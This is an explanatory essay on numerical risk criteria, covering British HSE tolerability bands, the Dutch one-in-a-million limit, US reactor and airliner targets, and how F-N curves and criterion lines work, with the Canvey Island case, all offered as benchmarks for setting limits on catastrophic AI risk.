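# Societal risk criteria and F-N curves as benchmarks for tolerable catastrophic AI risk

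## Tolerable risk and the limit of one in a million per year for one person

Risk criteria are numerical limits on the chance that an activity kills people. Safety regulators developed them for chemical works, nuclear power stations, railways and airliners. The most familiar kind limits the yearly chance that an industrial site kills a given neighbour. British and Dutch rules both use the figure of one in a million per year, but in quite different ways.

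Some AI researchers and developers think that advanced AI systems could kill millions of people, or everyone. Governments that limit the risk a refinery can impose on its neighbors offer the natural starting point for setting a limit for AI. But these limits are easy to misread, because "one in a million" is meaningless without the outcome, who is at risk, and the time period.

### What the numbers measure

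Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplaces and industrial hazards, explained its limits in two documents. It wrote *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992, first issued in 1988) because Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, had asked for published guidelines on tolerable risk. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE extended the scheme beyond the nuclear industry.

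HSE uses "hazard" to mean a potential for harm, such as the potential of a tank of chlorine to poison people. Risk is the chance that the hazard harms somebody in a stated way. In 1992 HSE defined risk more strictly as the probability that a specified undesirable event will occur within a specified period or as the result of a specified situation. A risk therefore always has at least two parts, an event and a probability.

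Engineers also use frequency, the number of events per unit of time, which unlike a probability can exceed one. In 1992 HSE put the worldwide frequency of chemical accidents with 100 or more deaths at about 0.25 per year. If such accidents occur independently and at a steady rate f, the probability of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−ft). This probability is 22% for one year and 92% for ten years, although the expected number of accidents over the ten years is 2.5. For rare events, the yearly frequency and probability are almost equal. A frequency of one in a thousand per year, for example, gives a yearly probability of 0.0009995. People in the field therefore use the two words interchangeably, mostly without harm.

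Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills one particular person. Suppose a chlorine tank releases its contents once in 10,000 years on average, the wind carries the gas towards a certain house one time in ten, and the gas kills a person standing there one time in five. The individual risk at that house is 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/5, or two in a million per year. In a real assessment, analysts repeat this calculation for every tank, pipe and kind of weather and add up the results.

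The "particular person" is usually hypothetical, defined by HSE as someone in a fixed relation to the hazard. For a nuclear site, this might be a child who never leaves the nearest house. If the resident near the chlorine tank spends half the year elsewhere, their risk falls from two in a million to one in a million, although the tank is unchanged. The choice of group also affects the figure. HSE pointed out that a national average risk of dying in a hang-glider would be meaningless, because almost nobody in the nation flies one. For Britons who did, HSE later listed one death per 116,000 flights and assumed 50 flights a year, which gives a risk of about 1 in 2,300 per year.

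Expected deaths per year, which engineers call potential loss of life, add up the harm across everyone exposed. The figure can be calculated by multiplying each accident scenario's frequency by the number of people it would kill and summing over the scenarios, or by summing the individual risks of everyone exposed. Both methods give the same result. If 300 people live near the chlorine tank and each faces a risk of two in a million per year, the expected deaths are 0.0006 per year, or one death in about 1,700 years.

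### The three British bands

HSE draws its framework as a triangle divided into three bands, with risk increasing towards the top. Risks in the top band are unacceptable, and HSE rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable. They are about as small as the risks people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually require further measures to reduce them. Risks in the middle band are tolerable.

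HSE chose the word "tolerable" because it is weaker than "acceptable". Tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit, believing that somebody is controlling it properly, and continuing to monitor and reduce it. For a risk to be tolerable, HSE requires the operator to assess it on the best available evidence, review it periodically, and keep it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a common phrase in British safety law.

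The test for what is reasonably practicable comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*. The court weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. An employer may decline a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so that the risk is insignificant in comparison. The legal test is deliberately weighted towards safety, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit test would excuse the employer as soon as costs exceeded benefits.

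In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, and doubled that for deaths from cancer. The figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death; it is not a price on a life. Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 risk of death per year, which makes 0.02 expected deaths per year. A new valve that halved the risk would avert 0.25 expected deaths over 25 years, a benefit worth £250,000 without discounting. If the valve cost £400,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would struggle to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At £20 million, the operator could argue that it was. HSE set no fixed ratio for gross disproportion in 2001, and left the size of the bias towards safety to depend on the circumstances. It did rule out considering whether the operator could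 afford the valve.

Within the tolerable band, HSE expects considerable effort just under the upper limit, even for a marginal reduction in risk, while near the bottom a further reduction may not be worth any spending. Most employers never calculate the balance between cost and risk, because HSE normally takes established good practice as proof that somebody has already struck it correctly. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites under the British rules on major chemical accidents, builds on the same scheme.

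The bands combine three ways of deciding how much safety is enough. HSE found regulators using these approaches and thought each was inadequate on its own.

An equity-based criterion starts from the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, it sets a limit on the risk to which anyone may be exposed. Regulators tend to apply it to worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality, which overstates risks and wastes money. A utility-based criterion compares the benefit of a precaution with its cost. It sets no upper limit on risk, so a sufficiently profitable activity could justify any risk to the few people who live beside it. A technology-based criterion demands state-of-the-art controls everywhere. In HSE's example, furniture makers would have to keep their workshops as clean as a pharmaceutical plant. In the framework, the equity-based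 criterion governs the top band and the utility-based criterion predominates in the two below, while technology-based standards supplement them in all three.

The equity criterion is the most restrictive of the three for AI because it is the only one under which a large enough benefit cannot justify a risk. Besides capping likelihood, HSE held that society regards some hazards as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme.

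### Where the British figures come from

HSE put three figures on the boundaries for risks of death:

- 1 in 1,000 per year is the most that any substantial group of workers should face for a large part of their working lives.
- 1 in 10,000 per year is the most that members of the public should face when someone imposes a risk on them in the wider interest of society.
- 1 in a million per year, for workers and public alike, marks the boundary between tolerable and broadly acceptable.

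HSE calls these figures guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. It based the figure for workers on the risks they already accepted. In 1992 HSE found that an annual risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that large groups of workers in any British industry ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, faced a higher risk. Over a forty-year career, an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 adds up to nearly 4%.

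HSE reasoned that the maximum risk for the public should be at least ten times lower than for workers, and set the limit at 1 in 10,000 per year. This happened to match the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident, which HSE mentioned as a comparison. By 1999 the British road figure had fallen to 1 in 16,800, but the limit did not change. Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit for large industrial plants and adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because it judged that they could broadly achieve it.

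The limit of one in a million per year is based on two comparisons. First, it adds only one part in ten thousand to the ordinary risk of dying, which HSE put at about one in a hundred per year averaged over a lifetime. Second, it is about the size of risks that people run without changing their behaviour. HSE's example in 1992 was electrocution at home, which killed about 40 people a year in Britain. By 2001 HSE had added that electricity also saves many more lives than it takes, through light, heat and life-support machines, and that many activities with such small risks together make a nation richer and healthier.

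This reasoning describes reasonably well which risks people ignore, but it is a weaker argument for why they should accept a risk from somebody else's plant. The person who might die from a faulty socket also gets the electricity, while a plant's neighbours may get very little. HSE partly concedes this by making the figure conditional on some benefit and proper precautions. The lifetime average also hides wide variation in background risk. British girls aged 5 to 14 died at a rate of 1 in 8,696 per year in 1999, so an extra one in a million would add nearly 1% to their risk, compared with a hundredth of a percent for the lifetime average. Such risks also add up. A hundred separate hazards at one in a million each would put a person at the public limit of 1 in 10,000, even though each hazard is on the edge of the broadly acceptable band.

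In practice the upper limits "rarely bite", as HSE put it. In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,438 in construction, all less than a tenth of the limit for workers. The limits date from agreements about the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. HSE's other reason matters more for AI. An activity that comes near the limits also alarms people, and their alarm often settles the matter before the limit is applied. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain set up a licensing system for adventure centres, even though the historic risk of death was low. Gas in the home killed only about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, which is inside the broadly acceptable band, but HSE still pursued landlords who skipped cheap safety checks.

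### The Dutch ceiling

In the Netherlands, the *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004) made one in a million per year a legal limit that authorities had to respect. The decree covered sites with dangerous substances: large chemical plants, certain railway yards, stations selling liquefied petroleum gas, warehouses, and cold stores with more than 400 kg of ammonia.

The decree defined "location-specific risk" as the yearly chance that a person who stayed at one spot outside the site, continuously and without protection, would die as a direct result of an accident at the site involving a dangerous substance. Analysts can calculate this risk even for an empty field, and can join points of equal risk to draw a contour on a map around the site.

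The limit was one in a million per year for homes, schools, hospitals, large offices and similar buildings. An authority had to observe it when licensing a new site, approving a change that increased the risk, or allowing building nearby. For less sensitive buildings, such as scattered houses, small shops and sports halls, one in a million was a target that the authority had to meet as far as possible. A planning decision could allow a risk of one in 100,000 for up to three years if measures already in place would bring the risk under the limit by then.

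The Netherlands has since moved its rules on safety around hazardous substances into the *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2024), a much larger decree on the quality of the living environment. A municipal notice in Gemeenteblad (2026), the gazette for Dutch local authorities, still defines location-specific risk as the yearly chance of death for one person who is present continuously and unprotected.

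A calculated risk of three in a million per year at someone's home would break the Dutch limit for a new site. In Britain it would be 33 times below the public limit, low in the tolerable band, where the ALARP test applies. The Dutch are probably not a hundred times stricter in practice, even though their limit is a hundred times lower. The Dutch calculation assumes a person who is always at home and outdoors, which raises the calculated risk. British practice is also tighter around new housing than the general limit suggests, because refusing permission for houses costs far less than rebuilding a factory. HSE advises against most housing where the risk exceeds ten in a million and raises no safety objection below one in a million, with closer scrutiny in between. *Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) compared the two systems and found that the same numerical criterion can mean different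 things in each country because their legal and historical settings differ so much, but that the resulting levels of risk and use of land are very similar.

### American reactors and airliners

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead tied its goals to the risks Americans already face. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to an average nearby person's risk of prompt death from all other accidents, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the local population's risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The NRC adopted these goals in a 1986 policy statement, which was not a regulation but shaped the guidelines the agency uses to judge safety improvements.

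A goal set as a percentage of background risk has to be converted to a number before anyone can use it. British figures for 1999 illustrate the conversion. HSE listed a yearly risk of 1 in 4,064 from accidents and other external causes and 1 in 387 from cancer. A tenth of a percent of each is about 1 in 4 million and 1 in 387,000. By this calculation, the American accident goal is stricter than the British and Dutch figure of one in a million, and the cancer goal is looser. Both goals also change with background risk. The accident goal becomes stricter if roads and workplaces become safer and looser if a country becomes more dangerous, which is odd for a standard of protection.

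Civil aviation uses a much smaller number. Under the guidance behind American and European certification rules for large airliners, each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft, should occur no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. The drafters derived this limit from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so a new design should have no more than one system-caused accident per ten million hours. The drafters then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them.

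### Converting between the units

One in a billion looks a thousand times stricter than one in a million. It isn't, or at least not in any way that the two numbers can show, as a conversion makes plain. The general form is:

yearly risk to a person = risk per unit of exposure × units of exposure per year × number of separate sources × chance that the event kills that person

Take a passenger who flies 100 hours a year. A hundred failure conditions at one in a billion each give one in ten million per flight-hour, and 100 hours bring that to 1 in 100,000 per year, assuming that nobody survives the crash. This is ten times the British and Dutch one in a million. Now take the aircraft. At 3,000 hours a year its yearly chance of a catastrophic system failure is about 1 in 3,300, and a fleet of 10,000 such aircraft would have three a year. All of these figures express the same design target. (Real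 flying is far safer than this allowance. HSE recorded one death per 125 million passenger journeys in Britain for 1991 to 2000, so a person would have to make 125 journeys a year to reach one in a million.)

The same difficulty arises with reactors, because a limit per plant does not limit the total risk in a country with many plants. Britain had about 35 power reactors in 1992. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a large release, the chance of one somewhere in the country would be about 1 in 2,900 per year. The per-plant figure covers nearly all the reactor risk to a person who lives beside one plant, but a government has to consider every plant, and HSE held that the risk that matters is the risk from the whole family of plants. An AI limit would also need to specify whether it applies to each model, each developer or the whole industry per year, since the same number could allow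 total risks that differ by a large factor.

Averaging over time can also mislead. The American goals are annual averages, and NRC (1998) noted that risk can be much higher for short periods, for instance when operators partly drain a reactor's cooling circuit during a shutdown. If the risk rises a hundredfold for three days, the yearly total less than doubles, so a plant could pass an annual test even though its risk on those three days was at a level nobody would license for a whole year.

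| Limit or goal | Figure | Unit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, workers | 1 in 1,000 | Per worker per year | Edge of the unacceptable band |
| Britain, public | 1 in 10,000 | Per person per year | Edge of the unacceptable band |
| Britain, everyone | 1 in a million | Per person per year | Edge of the broadly acceptable band |
| Netherlands (2004 decree) | 1 in a million | Per year at a fixed spot, per site | Legal ceiling for homes, schools and hospitals |
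| US reactors, prompt death | 0.1% of other accident risk | Average person near the plant, per year | Policy goal |
| US reactors, cancer | 0.1% of other cancer risk | Population near the plant, per year | Policy goal |
| Large airliners | 1 in a billion | Per flight-hour, per catastrophic failure condition | Certification target |

### One in a million for everyone alive

The smallest of the British figures is a risk of one in a million per year. If a technology imposed exactly that risk of death on each of the 8.2 billion people in the world, every one of them would be at the edge of the broadly acceptable band. The expected deaths would be 8,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 8,200 per year.

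The risk from a chemical plant fades with distance, so a limit on individual risk keeps total expected deaths low even without a separate limit on them. If 1,000 people live close enough to bear a risk of one in a million per year each, the expected deaths are one in a thousand years. If all 8.2 billion people in the world bore that risk, the same individual limit would permit 8,200 expected deaths per year, 8.2 million times as many.

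An expected 8,200 deaths per year can also arise in very different ways. If people died separately, in scattered accidents all over the world, the yearly count would almost always fall between 7,900 and 8,500. The same expected number would result from an accident that happened once in a thousand years on average and killed one person in every thousand, at random, or 8.2 million people at once. Each person's risk would still be one in a million per year. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing everybody would also give the same individual risk and expected deaths.

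Neither individual risk nor expected deaths can distinguish these cases. HSE accepted in 1992 that the risk to an individual is not an adequate measure of the total risk. British and Dutch regulators have separate criteria for accidents with many deaths, which limit how often an accident of a given size may happen.

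## How an F-N curve is built and what a criterion line means

An F-N curve shows how often an activity could kill many people at once. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. British and Dutch regulators draw their criteria for large accidents as lines on this graph.

Suppose analysts have studied a chemical plant and found five accidents that could kill people. They estimate the frequency and number of deaths for each, and sort the list with the deadliest first. Then they add up the frequencies from the top down.

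| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | F: this many deaths or more, per year | Frequency × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank bursts, wind towards the town | 200 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.0020 |
| Tank bursts, wind towards open country | 40 | 0.00008 | 0.00009 | 0.0032 |
| Pipe breaks during a delivery | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.00059 | 0.0050 |
| Fire in the loading bay | 3 | 0.002 | 0.00259 | 0.0060 |
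| Small leak | 1 | 0.006 | 0.00859 | 0.0060 |
| Total | | | | 0.0222 |

The fourth column, drawn as a graph, is the F-N curve, a staircase that goes down to the right. F is 0.00859 at one death, 0.00259 at two and three deaths, 0.00059 from four to ten, and so on until the curve ends at 200, because no accident on the list kills more people than that. Both axes are logarithmic, so each tenfold increase takes up the same distance. On ordinary axes, the rare, deadly accidents would be too close to the bottom of the graph to see.

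At N = 10, F is 0.00059 per year, so the plant can be expected to have an accident that kills ten or more people about once in 1,700 years. Accidents that kill exactly ten people are a little rarer, at once in 2,000 years.

The curve shows the frequency of N or more deaths because the frequency of exactly N depends on how finely the analysts divide the scenarios. If they replaced the accident that kills 40 people with five variants that kill 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42, each with a fifth of the frequency, the plant would be no safer, but the frequency of exactly 40 deaths would fall by 80%. F(38) would stay at 0.00009. A limit on exact numbers would therefore be easy to meet by dividing the scenarios finely enough. It would also fit poorly with a regulator's concerns, since a regulator who worries about accidents with 100 deaths presumably worries about accidents with 101 as well.

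Real curves need far more than five rows. Pattenden (2011), in *Societal Risk Assessment*, derived one for military explosives stores, where many different events could harm many groups of people, and both the events and the groups change over time. Where accidents are common enough, analysts can use records instead of imagined scenarios. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* does this for road, rail and air accidents from 1967 to 2001.

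### Expected deaths from the curve

The last column of the table gives the plant's expected deaths, 0.0222 per year, or one in about 45 years. The same total comes from the curve alone, by adding up F(N) for every whole number N:

expected deaths per year = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

This works because an accident that kills 40 people counts towards F(1), F(2) and every other value up to F(40), so its frequency enters the sum 40 times, which is the same as multiplying it by 40. For the invented plant, the sum is again 0.0222: 0.00859 for N = 1, plus 2 × 0.00259 for the next two values, 7 × 0.00059 for the next seven, 30 × 0.00009 for the next thirty and 160 × 0.00001 for the last 160.

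TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, explains that expected deaths equal the area under the curve. In its example, an accident that kills 10 people has a probability of 1 in 100 per year and another that kills 100 has a probability of 1 in 1,000, which makes 0.2 expected deaths per year, half from each. The area must be measured on linear axes, but F-N curves are usually drawn on logarithmic ones, which give the range from 100 to 1,000 deaths the same width as the range from 1 to 10. Readers therefore can't judge expected deaths by looking at the usual graph.

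### The criterion line

A criterion line sets the highest F that a regulator will tolerate at each N. It usually has the form

F(N) = C/N^a

and on logarithmic axes this is a straight line. C is the height of the line at N = 1, the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill anybody at all. The exponent a sets the slope. If a is 1, accidents that are ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, and if a is 2, they must be a hundred times as rare. British guidance uses a slope of 1 and the Dutch criterion a slope of 2.

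With C = 0.01 and a = 1, the line allows one fatal accident per century and one accident with 100 or more deaths per 10,000 years. The invented plant passes. It comes closest to the line at N = 1, where its frequency is 86% of the limit. At N = 200, its frequency is a fifth of the limit. With a = 2 and the same C, the plant exceeds the limit for three deaths and for every larger accident size on its list. The limit for an accident that kills 200 people is then once in 4 million years, and the plant's frequency is 40 times higher.

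The whole curve has to stay below the line, and checking scenarios one at a time is a mistake. Ten accidents that each kill 100 people, each with a frequency of 0.00009, would all pass separately against a limit of 0.0001, but their combined frequency is 0.0009, nine times the limit. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) warns chemical companies that tolerability criteria are maximums for all hazards combined, and that a company must adapt them before setting a target for a single accident.

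### How neutral is a slope of 1?

TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, another chapter from the Dutch textbook, follows the usual practice of calling a line with a = 1 "risk neutral" and a line with a = 2 "risk averse". For a plant with only one possible accident, "neutral" is exactly right, because the frequency of an accident on the a = 1 line times its deaths equals C, whatever its size. With C = 0.01, the plant could kill one person per century or 100 people every 10,000 years, and the expected deaths would be 0.01 per year either way. With a = 2, the accident with 100 deaths could happen only once in a million years, which makes its expected deaths a hundred times lower.

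The name fits less well once a plant has accidents of many sizes, because F is cumulative. If a plant's curve runs along the line with a = 1 at every N, its frequency of accidents with exactly N deaths is C/N − C/(N+1) = C/(N(N+1)), or roughly C/N². This plant could have accidents with exactly 100 deaths only about once in a million years, because accidents with more than 100 deaths make up the rest of the frequency the line allows at N = 100. A plant that had only accidents with exactly 100 deaths could have them a hundred times as often.

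On the plant whose curve follows the line, each tenfold range of accident sizes contributes almost the same number of expected deaths per year. Accidents that kill 10 to 99 people contribute 2.26 C, and accidents that kill 100 to 999 contribute 2.30 C. The line does not fix the total, which depends on how many of these ranges the plant's accidents span.

If the largest possible accident kills M people, the highest expected deaths that a line with a = 1 allows are

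C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M) ≈ C × (ln M + 0.58)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The total grows without limit as M increases, but slowly. For a = 2 the sum is C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), and it never exceeds π²/6 times C, about 1.64 C, however large the accidents get. Any slope above 1 gives a finite total, so a = 1 is exactly the borderline. The table shows the highest expected deaths per year for C = 0.01.

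| Largest accident counted | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 0.029 | 0.0155 |
| 1,000 deaths | 0.075 | 0.0164 |
| 1 million deaths | 0.144 | 0.0164 |
| 8.2 billion deaths | 0.234 | 0.0164 |

Extending the a = 1 line from a thousand deaths to everyone alive only triples the expected deaths it allows. With a = 2, the extension adds almost none, and accidents that kill more than ten people can make up only about 11% of the total.

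### From Farmer's limit to the Reactor Safety Study

Criterion lines go back to F. R. Farmer, a British engineer who wanted a numerical way to decide where to build nuclear power stations, instead of a general rule such as keeping reactors more than 50 km from any town. According to *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* (Momal, 2014), Farmer drew a diagram in 1967 with the size of a radioactive release on one axis and the average number of years between such releases on the other. His first line had a slope of 1, so a release ten times as large had to be ten times as rare. A few pages later he proposed a steeper line, on which a release ten times as large had to be about thirty times as rare, equivalent to an a of about 1.5.

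Farmer's axis showed radioactivity rather than deaths, so his line did not directly show the risk to people. Beattie (1975) assumed that a reactor just met the line, calculated the highest risk to any one member of the public, and suggested that this risk would be negligible.

Farmer's line also differs from a modern criterion line in describing how frequency is spread over releases of each particular size, rather than the frequency of releases of that size or larger (Munera and Yadigaroglu, 1986). If a line with a slope of 1 limited the frequency of exactly N deaths, it would allow C expected deaths at every N, and the total would grow in proportion to the size of the largest accident. Under a cumulative line with the same slope, the total grows with the logarithm of that size. A slope of 1 on a cumulative graph corresponds to a slope of about 2 on a graph like Farmer's.

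In the United States, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used F-N curves to compare nuclear accidents with other disasters. No American commercial reactor had yet had an accident with a significant radioactive release, so Norman Rasmussen's team had no historical record from which to draw a curve. They calculated one using fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

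The team plotted the result for 100 reactors beside curves for fires, explosions, dam failures, air crashes, earthquakes and hurricanes. They concluded that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. They estimated that their nuclear probabilities were uncertain by a factor of five in either direction, and left a "broader segment of society" to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

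The nuclear curve covered only deaths soon after an accident. The team left out later cancers because it had no comparable figures for the other disasters. This made the comparison consistent but excluded a harm that matters much more for a reactor than for a dam.

After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, especially its executive summary, the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called fault trees the best available tool, given adequate data. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed it greatly understated the margins of error. Data were often inadequate, some of the statistics were questionable, and the study team had been unable to quantify cases in which one cause disables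 several safety systems at once. The reviewers also thought the executive summary described the study poorly, playing down the uncertainty and the full consequences of an accident.

The NRC accepted these findings in a January 1979 policy statement. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable, though it supported wider use of the method. The nuclear industry was less concerned. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier reviews by the power companies' research institute, concluded that the study understated risk by less than a factor of four, if at all, and more likely overstated it.

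Even a hundredfold error in the nuclear curve would not close a 10,000-fold gap, so for early deaths the broad ranking was more reliable than the numbers behind it. Curves close to a criterion line don't have that margin. If a plant's calculated frequency is half the limit, but the true frequency could be five times the calculated one, it is unclear whether the plant meets the criterion.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

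Even when their F-N curves are perfectly accurate, one plant can fail a criterion while another with more expected deaths passes. With the line F(N) = 0.01/N again, the limit at N = 100 is 1 in 10,000 per year. A plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people and has a frequency of 1.1 in 10,000 per year fails, though its expected deaths are only 0.011 per year. A second plant, whose curve lies exactly on the line up to N = 1,000, passes with expected deaths of about 0.075 per year, nearly seven times as many. In *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineering consultant Høj makes the same point with curves that all just pass. Those with a single accident have 0.01 expected deaths, and one that touches the line throughout has 7.5 times as many.

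The owner of the failing plant could even get it to pass by making it more dangerous on average. Suppose she cuts the frequency of the large accident to 1 in 10,000 per year and saves money by letting smaller accidents become more frequent, until the curve reaches the line at every N up to 100. The plant now passes, but its expected deaths have risen from 0.011 to 0.052 per year.

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that such criteria can give unreasonable conclusions and are also inconsistent. The verdict depends only on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line, and the rest of the curve makes no difference. That explains the unreasonable conclusions. The charge of inconsistency is more serious, and Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, set out the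 argument in steps:

1. If two systems are each just tolerable, the two taken together should be just tolerable. Likewise, two tolerable systems should make a tolerable whole, and two intolerable systems an intolerable one.
2. Accident frequencies add up, so the combined system's F at each N is the sum of the two separate values.
3. The combined system should therefore have the sum of the two allowances. If each system has the limit 1/N, the pair has the limit 2/N.
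4. Let one system kill 10 people once in 10 years, and the other kill 100 people once in 100 years. Each lies exactly on its own line and is just tolerable.
5. Together they have a frequency of 0.11 for 10 or more deaths, against a limit of 0.2, and 0.01 for 100 or more, against a limit of 0.02. The pair uses at most 55% of its allowance, so it is well inside the limit and not on the edge.

The criterion therefore breaks the rule in the first step. If both accidents are 10% more frequent, each system fails on its own, but together they use only about 61% of the joint allowance and pass, even though assessing them together makes nobody safer. This happens because the two systems have their worst points at different accident sizes, so each can use allowance that the other leaves unused. A limit on expected deaths doesn't have this problem, because both the limits and the expected deaths add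 up across systems.

A regulator might dispute the third step, since real criteria often give each site the same line, however much its owner builds there. The two just-tolerable systems would then fail if they counted as one site, because their combined 0.11 exceeds the limit of 0.1. This objection doesn't defend F-N lines in particular, because any fixed limit per site, including one on expected deaths, rewards an owner for dividing a site in two. But it does show that whether systems pass can depend on where the regulator draws the boundary between them.

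Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule that minimises expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. Such a rule uses the entire curve and can still count large accidents more heavily if society wants that.

Defenders of criterion lines reply that the line is a prompt for scrutiny, not a decision rule. Dutch practice partly supports them. According to TU Delft, an authority has to justify its decision when a site exceeds the line, and also has to justify accepting the risk when a site stays below it. The plant with 0.011 expected deaths would therefore not automatically lose its licence, nor would the plant with 0.075 automatically get one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) similarly recommends that limits on AI risk should for now inform decisions but not determine them. It does so for a different reason, mainly that estimates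 of AI risk are still so unreliable, and it recommends relying on the limits more directly if the estimates improve.

The reply answers the charge that using the line leads to bad decisions. It is weaker against the complaint that the line puts the focus on the wrong plant, but anyone who has the curve can fix that by adding up F(N) and reporting the expected deaths beside it. The deeper disagreement is over what the limit is for. If its purpose is to keep average harm low, Evans and Verlander are right that a line is a poor tool. But a regulator may instead want accidents with 100 or more deaths to happen no more than once in 10,000 years. Only the plant at 1.1 in 10,000 breaks that limit, whatever the two plants' average harm.

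## The British and Dutch criteria for accidents with many deaths

Britain's criterion for large accidents is a single point on the F-N graph. In 2001 HSE proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if a single major industrial activity could cause one more than once in 5,000 years. The Dutch criterion is a line, F(N) = 0.001/N² for accidents with ten or more deaths. It is far stricter, and at 1,000 deaths it allows a frequency 10,000 times lower than the line British practitioners draw through HSE's point. Neither criterion automatically bans an activity that exceeds it, and both have weaker legal standing than the limits on individual risk.

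### Canvey Island

The British figure comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. In the 1970s about 33,000 people lived there beside large stores of gas, oil and chemicals, with more petrochemical works on the mainland nearby. The only two roads off the island met at one roundabout. Two companies also had permission to build oil refineries there. In July 1974 the local MP, Sir Bernard Braine, held up the House of Commons overnight with a speech, and the government agreed to an inquiry into revoking one of the permissions. The inspector recommended revoking it, but one of his assessors suggested first studying all the risks in the area together, and ministers postponed their decision until that was done.

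According to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament, ministers asked for the study in 1976, and the safety directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority carried it out for HSE. The team visited each installation, identified possible accidents, and estimated how likely each was and how many casualties it would cause. HSE told the team to err on the side of pessimism.

The report, published in June 1978, found that none of the companies had systematically examined the few accidents that could seriously harm people outside their fences. The team proposed higher containment walls around tanks, water sprays to dilute leaks of toxic hydrogen fluoride, and strict observance of the speed limit for ships in the estuary. These measures would cut the risk by half, and probably by three-quarters. HSE concluded that the existing plants could stay open and the new refineries could go ahead,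 provided the companies made the improvements.

In a Commons debate that August, Braine called the conclusion about the refineries "lunatic" (Hansard, 1978). He complained that the team had averaged the risk over an area nine miles long, which hid a much higher risk to the families next to the gas terminal. He also described a public meeting at which the team had failed to convince about a thousand residents. Guy Barnett, a junior environment minister, replied that HSE saw no need to close any existing installation if its talks with the companies went well. The debate was on a motion to adjourn for the summer, so MPs did not vote on whether the risk was tolerable.

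A second study followed in 1981. *Recommendations on land use*, which the board investigating the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot published in 2008, gives the benchmark that resulted from the two studies as an accident with 500 deaths once in 5,000 years. That risk was just tolerable, while the somewhat higher risk before the improvements was not. According to HSE, Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers deemed the risk just tolerable.

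The Canvey decision is fairly weak evidence of what a society will tolerate. Ministers declined to close existing plants that made up a significant part of the country's oil and gas industry, over the objections of the people living next to them. The risk estimates were also pessimistic. If the true risk was lower than the calculated figure, ministers tolerated less risk than that figure, and a later site assessed with best estimates would face an easier test than Canvey did.

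### From 500 deaths to 50

The Canvey figure became a general benchmark through a study of dangerous goods in transport, which a government advisory committee finished in 1991 after five years' work. The study covered chlorine, ammonia, liquefied petroleum gas and petrol on roads and railways, the ports that handled dangerous cargoes, and explosives. According to *Risks from the Transport of Explosives* (Williamson, 1992), the committee compared its results with Canvey because the risks there were similar enough to those in transport to allow a limited comparison, and had been through the most searching technical and political assessment.

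The committee drew a line with a slope of 1 through the Canvey point of 500 deaths and 1 in 5,000 per year, which gives F(N) = 0.1/N. It drew a second line a thousand times lower and treated risks below it as negligible. None of the risks in the study was intolerable, and few were negligible.

In 1992, HSE described the same Canvey risk as a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. Casualties include the injured, so the two descriptions agree if about one in three casualties dies. Misreading casualties as deaths would loosen the benchmark threefold.

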